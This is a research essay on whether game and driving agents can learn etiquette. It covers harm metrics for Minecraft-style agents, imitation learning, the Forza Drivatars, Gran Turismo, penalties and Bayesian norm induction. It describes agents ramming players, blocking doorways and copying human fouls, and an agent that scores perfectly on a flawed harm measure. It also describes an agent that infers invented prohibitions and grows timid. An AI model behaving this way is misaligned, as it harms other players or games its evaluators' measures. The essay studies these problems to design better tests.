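An automated judge can't take consent into account if it receives only a list of actions. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) includes instructions that let agents report each other, which can lead to a ban. A language model reads a list of norms and an agent's recent actions, then decides whether the agent broke a norm. Its instructions forbid assumptions about the wider context or unstated norms. This protects agents from invented rules, but a judge with these limits would miss an owner's request to demolish a wall unless the request was in the list of actions.

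### A house with missing walls and a blocked doorway

The measure works well for an agent that takes its wood from someone's house. If the agent removes 60 wooden blocks in an hour and each takes the owner five seconds to replace, the loss is 300 seconds per hour. The log records whose house it was and whether the agent put anything back, but not why the agent chose the house over the forest.

An agent that takes 60 blocks from other players' buildings may take them all in a single visit, so testers should report the number of separate incidents as well as the total. An agent that strips one house in 100 hours differs from one that takes a few blocks from a different neighbour every hour, even if the totals match.

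However, the same agent could dismantle a whole BASALT village and get a perfect score. The game generates those villages, so no player placed the blocks and the program would find no owner. Testers can fix this by saving a copy of the village at the start and treating its blocks as property.

An agent that blocks a doorway without breaking anything is harder to catch. If it fills the doorway with stone, the program records the agent as the stone's owner. When the residents dig their way in, the program counts them as breaking the agent's property. To avoid this, the program needs a record of who controls the land as well as who placed the block.

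If the agent stands in the doorway, the block log contains nothing, so testers need a record of players' movements. Suppose people use the door 12 times an hour and normally take 2 seconds to get through, but take 20 seconds with the agent there. The agent delays them by 12 × 18, or 216, seconds per hour. The table adds this delay to the replacement time, and assumes that the human players also delay others by 10 seconds per hour.

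| Player | Others' blocks broken per hour | Broken without permission | Delay to others | Total time lost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human | 90 | 2 | 10 s | 20 s |
| Idle player | 0 | 0 | 0 s | 0 s |
| Agent that takes wood | 60 | 60 | 0 s | 300 s |
| Agent in the doorway | 0 | 0 | 216 s | 216 s |

If testers count only blocks, an agent standing in a doorway looks as harmless as an idle player. Measuring how long other players are delayed shows the difference, but only if the idle player stands somewhere else. An idle player in the same doorway would delay people just as long, so the agent would seem to have done no harm. Testers should therefore put the idle player at the server's usual starting point or at random places.

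They could also open a second door. If the agent stays where it is, it may just have stopped there. If it keeps moving to whichever door people try to use, it is responding to them, so the blocking is much less likely to be accidental.

The delay still leaves out players who see the blocked door and give up, because they never pass through. Complaints could reveal some of these cases, but players may complain more readily about a bot, so testers should check how often players complain when a human stands in the same doorway.

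## Whether imitation alone transmits etiquette

On a server where people seldom rob each other, an agent that copies them might leave other players' chests alone without being told to. Its developers would then need only recordings of decent people, with no blame rules, land records or penalties. In *BeTAIL*, Weaver, Tang and colleagues (2024) similarly justify copying human racers by saying that an artificial driver should behave in ways that fit "the written and social rules of the race".

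The case for relying on imitation has three premises:

1. People mostly keep the norms, so recordings of their play contain them.
2. A good imitator reproduces the conduct in the recordings.
3. The agent goes on behaving that way when it plays for itself.

If all three are true, the agent ends up with roughly the manners of its demonstrators. Gran Turismo Sophy is not evidence for or against this, because it learned from a reward function, "not from human demonstrations", according to Sony AI. Its early barging and later restraint are evidence about how to design rewards and penalties.

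### Fouls in the recordings

Recordings of human drivers and players include their fouls. In *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two drivers in NAVSIM, a large collection of recorded road driving, one going the wrong way in the opposite lane in Singapore and the other turning left against a traffic light in Las Vegas. They warn that an imitator may blindly copy such behaviour. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) expect that a game agent trained on a large body of play will also pick up the habits of novices and malicious players.

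A defender of imitation can accept this. If people foul in 2 percent of their passing attempts and the agent does too, it is no worse than the average player. For many games that is a reasonable standard.

But the average may hide large differences between drivers. One driver in 20 might foul in 40 percent of attempts while the other 19 never do. An agent that bases each action on its last few seconds of driving could switch from one style to the other. Once it has shoved another driver, its recent driving resembles the rough driver's, so it becomes more likely to copy what the rough driver would do next.

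Developers can also raise the share of fouls by accident if they keep only successful recordings, which they may do to avoid training an agent that copies failure. Suppose drivers make 1,000 passing attempts, of which 20 are fouls. Fouls succeed 80 percent of the time and clean attempts 50 percent, so 16 fouls and 490 clean attempts succeed. Fouls then make up 3.2 percent of the 506 successful passes, up from 2 percent of all attempts.

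Each such selection multiplies the odds of a foul by 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6. If the developers then let the agent race and trained the next agent on its successful passes, the share of fouls would grow again. After five selections it would reach about 18 percent, provided that the success rates stayed the same and each agent copied its recordings exactly. If the developers counted success after penalties, and stewards punished enough fouls that only 30 percent still gained a place, one selection would instead reduce the share to 1.2 percent.

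Most recordings don't include penalties, because the stewards' decision comes later or is stored elsewhere. An agent trained to imitate these recordings therefore has data showing that a driver shoved a rival and gained a place, but not whether the stewards penalized the move.

Drivers in recorded races know about the penalties and drive accordingly, so the recordings already reflect the deterrent, but only from the penalties those drivers faced. Recordings from a lobby without enforcement will reflect that lobby's manners, even if the developers later use the agent in races with strict stewards.

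### Norms that consist of not doing something

Even perfectly clean recordings show a norm mainly through what people didn't do. When a driver on the inside of a corner leaves room for the car outside, the recording looks the same whether the driver respects the rival's right to the space, is going too slowly to drift that far out, or would gain nothing by drifting wide.

An imitator may not need to know why its demonstrators behaved as they did. If it leaves room wherever they did, its opponents have nothing to complain about. The reason matters once circumstances change. Beginners may never dive down the inside because they can't brake late enough. If an agent copied them and its developers then trained it to go faster, it would learn to brake late without ever having seen a driver with that skill hold back. In a building game, people might leave a neighbour's house standing only because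 they can get wood from a forest next door. An agent would learn little from their recordings about how to behave where there are no trees.

Courtesy also takes up very little of a recording. The human laps that Weaver and colleagues used as a benchmark last about 121 seconds, or roughly 1,200 actions at ten a second. A half-second shove takes five actions, so an agent could match the human action 99.6 percent of the time and still shove someone on every lap. A high overall match is almost no evidence of good manners unless researchers also measure the match separately in encounters.

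An agent trained by imitation may commit fouls that no demonstrator committed. If half the drivers pass a slow car on the left and half on the right, an agent that predicts the average steering angle will drive straight into the back of the car. Agents that choose among several likely actions avoid this mistake, but they also reproduce the demonstrators' less common actions, including fouls.

### Errors that take the agent off the recorded path

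A small mistake can put an agent in a position that its demonstrators never reached. If it brakes slightly late, it ends up closer to the car ahead than any of them did, and it has no example to follow. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong, which may take it even further from the demonstrations.

Even rare mistakes of this kind can cause collisions. If one action in 1,000 takes the agent into an unfamiliar position, it has about a 70 percent chance of making at least one such mistake in a lap of 1,200 actions. The agent may recover in open space, but the same mistake causes a collision when another car is a few inches away. The other driver can't tell whether the agent copied a foul or drifted into an unfamiliar position.

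Researchers can reduce the problem by correcting the agent as it practises in the game. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a 2026 survey of driver models, distinguishes between open-loop imitation, where the agent generates a fixed path from one observation, and closed-loop imitation, where it responds to new observations at every step. Several methods train agents in a closed loop.

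*RLFTSim*, a 2026 study of simulated traffic, includes examples of how an agent trained by imitation can fail to copy good behavior without enough correction. In one recorded scene, a car entering a roundabout avoids a pedestrian. A traffic model trained on recordings fails to yield and hits the pedestrian, but after further training by reinforcement learning it avoids the pedestrian. The researchers chose the scene as an illustration, so it can't show how often this happens.

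### Forza's copied drivers

The largest trial of teaching racing etiquette by imitation took place in the Forza games. Since 2005, Forza's computer-controlled drivers, called Drivatars, have learned in some form from players. Engadget's *Forza Motorsport 5's 'Drivatar' system fine-tunes the competition* (2013) explains that the first version learned only from the player's own console. For Forza Motorsport 5, Turn 10 Studios collected driving data from players over the internet and used it for every opponent in the game.

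In an interview quoted by Operation Sports, Dan Greenawalt, who directed the game, described how the system could learn a dubious habit. He imagined a driver who brakes suddenly in front of a following car. The system does not need to identify the manoeuvre. If 300,000 of a million players do it, the system learns that people do it and where. In ScreenCrush's *Forza Motorsport 5’s Drivatars Will Drive Like Real People, Not Cheap AI*, he similarly said that the Drivatars learned to cut corners because people do.

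The habits could also outlast the game in which players formed them. Gamereactor's *Your Forza 5 and Horizon 2 Drivatars are already racing* reports that Turn 10 carried millions of data points from two earlier games into Forza Motorsport 6. Softpedia's *Players can choose less violent AI for their competitors* reports that Turn 10 also let players tone down the AI's behavior.

In 2023, Turn 10 stopped making its AI drivers copy players. Chris Esaki, creative director of the new Forza Motorsport, said the studio had "ripped it all out" because if players drove like hooligans or crashed into other cars, "that'll come through into the game" (Gamer Matters, *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won’t Learn How To Drive*, 2023). Gamer Matters adds that earlier games had needed a "Limit Aggression" setting, and it blames the players' conduct mostly on the lack of consequences for cutting corners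 and ramming other cars.

The Drivatar system's developers had every reason to want it to work, so their conclusion that it didn't is good evidence that imitation can transmit fouls. It is weaker evidence about courtesy. Turn 10 did not publish how often players and their Drivatars fouled, so the Drivatars may have driven more or less cleanly than the players they copied. A Drivatar that rammed people may have learned this from its player, or it may have copied a careful player inaccurately.

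Turn 10 trained the replacement to drive as fast as the fastest real drivers, without copying the general public. Wccftech reports that the studio rebuilt both the controller, which steers and brakes, and the line that the cars follow. According to Top Gear, some players still found the new drivers erratic or overly aggressive and complained of abrupt braking. Turn 10 says in *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (2025) that it has since improved passing and reduced unnecessary braking. An agent's aggressive driving is therefore not a sign that it learned to drive that way from people.

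A case from May 2026 shows how hard it is to trace a bad habit to its source. In Windows Central's *WHY IS HE ALWAYS BULLYING ME*, players of Forza Horizon 6 complain about bowie knife99, a Drivatar that supposedly rams people more than human griefers do. Insider Gaming's *Who is BowieKnife99?* treats it as one of the drivers the developers coded themselves. Smith (2026), in *Forza Horizon 6 Players Are Being Tormented By An Aggressive Driver Online*, treats it as the Drivatar of a real player. If Smith is right, comparing that player's ramming rate with the Drivatar's would test whether the habit came from the player.

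It isn't certain that bowie knife99 was unusually rough. Once the name was famous, players had a reason to notice and film the Drivatar, and some began ramming it in revenge. On 22 May, soon after the launch, Playground Games' *Thank You for Playing Forza Horizon 6!* (2026) acknowledged complaints that Drivatars were too fast but didn't mention ramming. But Playground Games' *Forza Horizon 6 Italian Exotics Release Notes* (2026) describes a July update that reduced "excessive AI collisions on corner entries", so the problem extended beyond one driver.

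### Gran Turismo laps without opponents

Weaver and colleagues trained their agents on much cleaner material, recordings of expert players in Gran Turismo Sport. They had 49 laps on the Lago Maggiore track, about an hour and a half of driving. They first trained a neural network to predict the expert's next action from the last few moments of driving. It finished some laps at Lago Maggiore but none on a track it had not seen.

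The agent then practised in the game. A second network learned to distinguish the experts' driving from the agent's, and the agent earned more reward the harder its driving was to distinguish from theirs. The agent could add only a small correction to each action the first network predicted, at most 5 percent of full steering or throttle in the main test. It completed every lap, and its best average lap time at Lago Maggiore was about 126 seconds, compared with the experts' 121.5. It also steered much more smoothly than an agent trained without the first network.

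These results support the idea that practice can keep an imitator close to human driving, but they don't show that it learned etiquette. The recordings came from time trials, in which players race the clock, so they contained no examples of a driver leaving room for a rival. The agent also received information only about its own car and the track, so it would not have known if a rival was there.

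With suitable recordings, the same method could in principle teach etiquette. If experts leave room and the agent doesn't, the second network can learn to detect the difference and lower the agent's reward. However, it would need data on the other cars and enough examples of close racing to learn a difference that lasts half a second. It would also reward the agent for reproducing the experts' fouls.

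### Minecraft agents that learn from video

Minecraft gives agents far more material to learn from, and it has property they can damage. Jelley and colleagues describe VPT, an agent that learned from 70,000 hours of Minecraft video. Video doesn't show which keys the player pressed, so another model had to infer the actions first. The developers then fine-tuned the agent by reinforcement learning, with fixed rewards for particular tasks.

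The fine-tuning stage makes it harder to draw conclusions about imitation. If the agent raids a village afterward, it may have copied the raid from a video or learned that raiding earns reward. Researchers would need to test it before and after fine-tuning to tell which.

Researchers could reuse the question BASALT's judges answered about harm to the village. They could compare the answers for an agent trained on video, the same agent after fine-tuning, and people, all starting in the same worlds. They would also need to check whether each agent or person built anything.

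The same applies to any agent that learns from recorded play. Finishing tasks, following instructions or coping with unfamiliar games shows skill. These results are evidence about etiquette only if the tasks include other players or their property and the evaluators count the harm the agent does to them.

### Adding penalties to imitation

Researchers who train driving systems have long combined imitation with penalties. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a driving agent on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. Training maximized

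expected total reward + λ × average log-probability of the recorded human actions

The number λ sets how much weight imitation gets. The recordings guide the agent in common situations, but it has only the reward in situations they don't cover. Lu and colleagues kept the reward simple, with one penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle and one for getting too close to the edge of the road. They left everything else about good driving to imitation.

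In the most difficult situations, an agent trained with both imitation and a reward that included penalties failed, by colliding or leaving the road, at least 38 percent less often than one trained only by imitation. It also failed about 40 percent less often than an agent trained only on the reward, which swerved and accelerated abruptly.

The experiment measured safety, not courtesy. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react to the agent. If the agent cut in front of one without touching it, that vehicle didn't brake and the manoeuvre didn't count as a failure. The penalty for getting close to other vehicles would also need changing for racing, where cars often run much less than a metre apart. A racing agent that avoided such gaps would back out of most side-by-side battles.

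Newer results show that a penalty helps only with the norms it covers. *AXE*, a November 2026 report on a driving system, describes a planner that chooses among 8,192 paths taken from recorded driving. The planner scores the paths on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and resembling human driving. Its training labels omit the state of traffic lights, so it can drive through a red light, even though human drivers usually stop.

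Lian and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could improve on human driving. Their system starts from a human's path, tries variations such as turning more or braking earlier, and learns which ones score better. They ran it on scenes where the human driver had scored below 80 out of 100.

| Measure | Human driver | Path after improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 50.0 | 60.8 |
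| Obeying traffic lights | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| Keeping to the lane | 46.2 | 66.5 |
| Smoothness between successive plans | 56.6 | 49.3 |

The system corrected some of the human drivers' faults, but most of the shortfall at traffic lights remained and the ride became less smooth. When it started from an imitator's path instead of a human's, it scored 87.9 on the full test, below the human drivers' 90.3.

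The scoring could hide copied offences. If the human driver scores zero on a measure in a scene, the benchmark leaves that measure out of the agent's overall score. This avoids penalising an agent where a rule makes no sense, such as when a driver has to cross a line to get round an obstacle. But an agent that ran a red light would lose no points if the human had run it too. A racing benchmark that excused every foul the human also committed would hide copied fouls in the same way.

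### Choosing among copied habits

Developers can also let an agent copy everything and then train it towards the behaviour they prefer. Jelley and colleagues tried this in Bleeding Edge, a game between two teams of four. They trained an agent on 9,875 hours of recorded play from 8,788 matches. Each player starts on a small island and has to reach one of three jump pads, which launch players onto the main island in different directions. For their test, the researchers wanted an agent that always used the same pad.

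The first agent reached a pad in 56 percent of 1,000 attempts. It used all three pads but went to the middle one most often, as players do. After further training on 300 successful recordings, it reached a pad in 89 percent of attempts. A program then compared pairs of the agent's attempts and ranked those that ended at the chosen pad higher. A reward model learned from these comparisons, and after about a day of practice with that reward, the agent reliably went to the left pad.

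The right pad was harder. After the same amount of practice, the agent reached it only about 40 percent of the time. Just 1 percent of the successful trips to the right pad had begun at the starting points on the right-hand side. The agent hardly ever went right from those points, so there was little to reward. The researchers solved this by first retraining the agent on the best fifth of its attempts.

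The same difficulty could arise with etiquette. If an agent almost never gives a place back after an unfair pass, reviewers will have few or no examples to prefer. Developers would have to add demonstrations of this behavior before preferences could make it more common. They would also need to choose the best fifth of the attempts carefully, since a shove may put an attempt in that group.

The experiment shows that preferences can select one habit from a mixture, but that habit was a route rather than a courtesy. The preferences also came from a program that checked, without mistakes, which pad an agent had reached. People judging whether a pass was fair would be far less consistent.

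### Working out a norm by watching

The best evidence for the hopeful view comes from agents that do more than copy. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, a newcomer watches others and works out which rules would explain their behaviour. It treats restraint as informative when a selfish player would probably have acted differently. For each possible norm, it updates its belief by

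new odds = old odds × P(action if the norm exists) / P(action if it doesn't)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that when drivers could gain by running a rival wide, those who follow a norm of leaving room do so 95 percent of the time and those who don't follow it leave room 50 percent of the time. Each time a driver leaves room in that situation, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of 1.9. An observer who initially thought the norm had a 5 percent chance of existing would put that chance above 95 percent after ten such observations.

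If the driver couldn't easily have reached the rival's line anyway, even a selfish driver would leave room, say, 94 percent of the time. Each observation then raises the odds by only about 1 percent, and the observer would need 557 of them. Because it can be unclear why someone didn't do something, the observer learns most from cases where the driver was tempted to do it, and needs to know what would have tempted the driver.

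Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a small world where agents gather apples and a river becomes polluted unless someone cleans it. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including not taking apples from other agents' territory and paying the agent who cleans the river. The newcomer considered 68 possible norms and, after watching for 300 steps, identified 83 percent of the real ones on average. Agents that learn from punishments alone have needed millions of steps.

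However, only 32 percent of the norms the newcomer accepted were real. With five real norms, that works out to about four correct ones and nine false ones. Some of the false norms overlapped with real ones, such as a rule with a slightly different pollution limit. Others covered situations that never arose. For instance, regular cleaning kept the river from becoming more than 55 percent polluted, so the newcomer concluded that agents must not move when pollution was above that level. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan call these "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

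The newcomer made the opposite mistake with the duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the newcomer's confidence in the norm reached only about 40 percent. Similarly, if drivers in a racing game try to give back places they gained unfairly but rarely get the chance, an observer might conclude that they have no duty to do so.

False norms can be harmful. An agent with nine invented prohibitions could become as timid as the early version of Sophy that pulled over for everyone. But following an unnecessary rule about a polluted river may harm nobody.

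The method also depends on several assumptions:

- The newcomer can see everything that the others see and do.
- It has a good model of what each agent would do out of self-interest.
- The others share the same norms and already know them.
- The real norms are on its list of 68 candidates.
- It has a built-in cost for breaking any norm it believes in.

Human players violate most of these assumptions. They have private aims, disagree about norms and play where an observer can't see them. The last assumption matters most for the argument about imitation, because the agent learns the norm by watching but follows it only because its designers built in a penalty for breaking it. An agent that only imitates has neither a stated rule nor such a penalty.

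Norms can also fade as agents learn from one another. In another experiment, new agents replaced old ones and learned from those still present. Prohibitions survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the agents eventually forgot all the original duties, even when they lived for 600 steps. A duty arises only occasionally and may apply to a single role, so newcomers see it less often. If agents in a game increasingly learn from recordings of other agents, they might keep the norms against ramming but lose the custom of giving back a place.

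### An experiment to separate the explanations

A direct test would train otherwise identical agents on three versions of the same recordings, in which stewards have judged every close encounter:

- **All recordings:** fouls appear as often as they did in the original races.
- **Clean only:** the researchers replace each foul with a clean encounter of the same kind.
- **Penalty-labelled:** fouls remain, and each encounter has a label that shows whether it deserved a penalty. During the test, the researchers set the label to "no penalty".

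The three sets should be the same size and contain the same mix of situations. Deleting every race with a foul would also remove most of the hectic racing, including the agent's best examples of recovering from trouble. Jelley and colleagues found tentative evidence of this problem. An agent trained only on their 300 selected recordings failed about 20 percent of the time, twice as often as one first trained on all the recordings, and it was worse at recovering when it went off course.

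All the agents and the human demonstrators would then drive the same staged encounters. Some encounters should resemble the recordings, and others should be of a kind that the researchers removed from all three sets, such as two cars entering a chicane side by side. The table gives invented results for three explanations, assuming that people foul in 2 of 100 encounters of either kind. Each cell lists fouls per 100 familiar encounters, then fouls per 100 unfamiliar ones.

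| Training recordings | Imitation transmits norms | Imitation transmits only specific habits | Errors cause most fouls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 / 2 | 2 / 8 | 6 / 12 |
| Clean only | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 8 | 6 / 12 |
| Penalty-labelled | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 5 | 6 / 12 |

If imitation transmits norms, the agents will behave as well in the chicane as anywhere else. If it transmits only habits, cleaning the recordings will help in familiar encounters but not in new ones. Labels may then help a little in new encounters, because the agents have seen what draws a penalty. If errors cause most of the fouls, the choice of recordings hardly matters, and the developers should give the agents more practice.

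Distinguishing a rate of 2 fouls per 100 encounters from 0.2 per 100 would take about 520 independent encounters per agent, and more if the encounters are correlated. The researchers should also train each version several times, since one run may be unusually rough, and count completed passes, so that an agent can't score well by hanging back. Another agent, trained only on solo laps, would show how many fouls come from not knowing how to race near others.

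The staged encounters should vary in how much an agent can gain from a foul. An agent that leaves room even when a shove would win the race has learned more than one that does so only when a shove would gain nothing.

Finally, the researchers could briefly train every agent on finishing position alone, with no penalty for contact, and repeat the encounters. Developers often tune an imitator this way to make it competitive. If an imitator's courtesy disappeared after a few hours of this training, imitation would have given it good habits to start with, but developers would still need penalties to preserve them.
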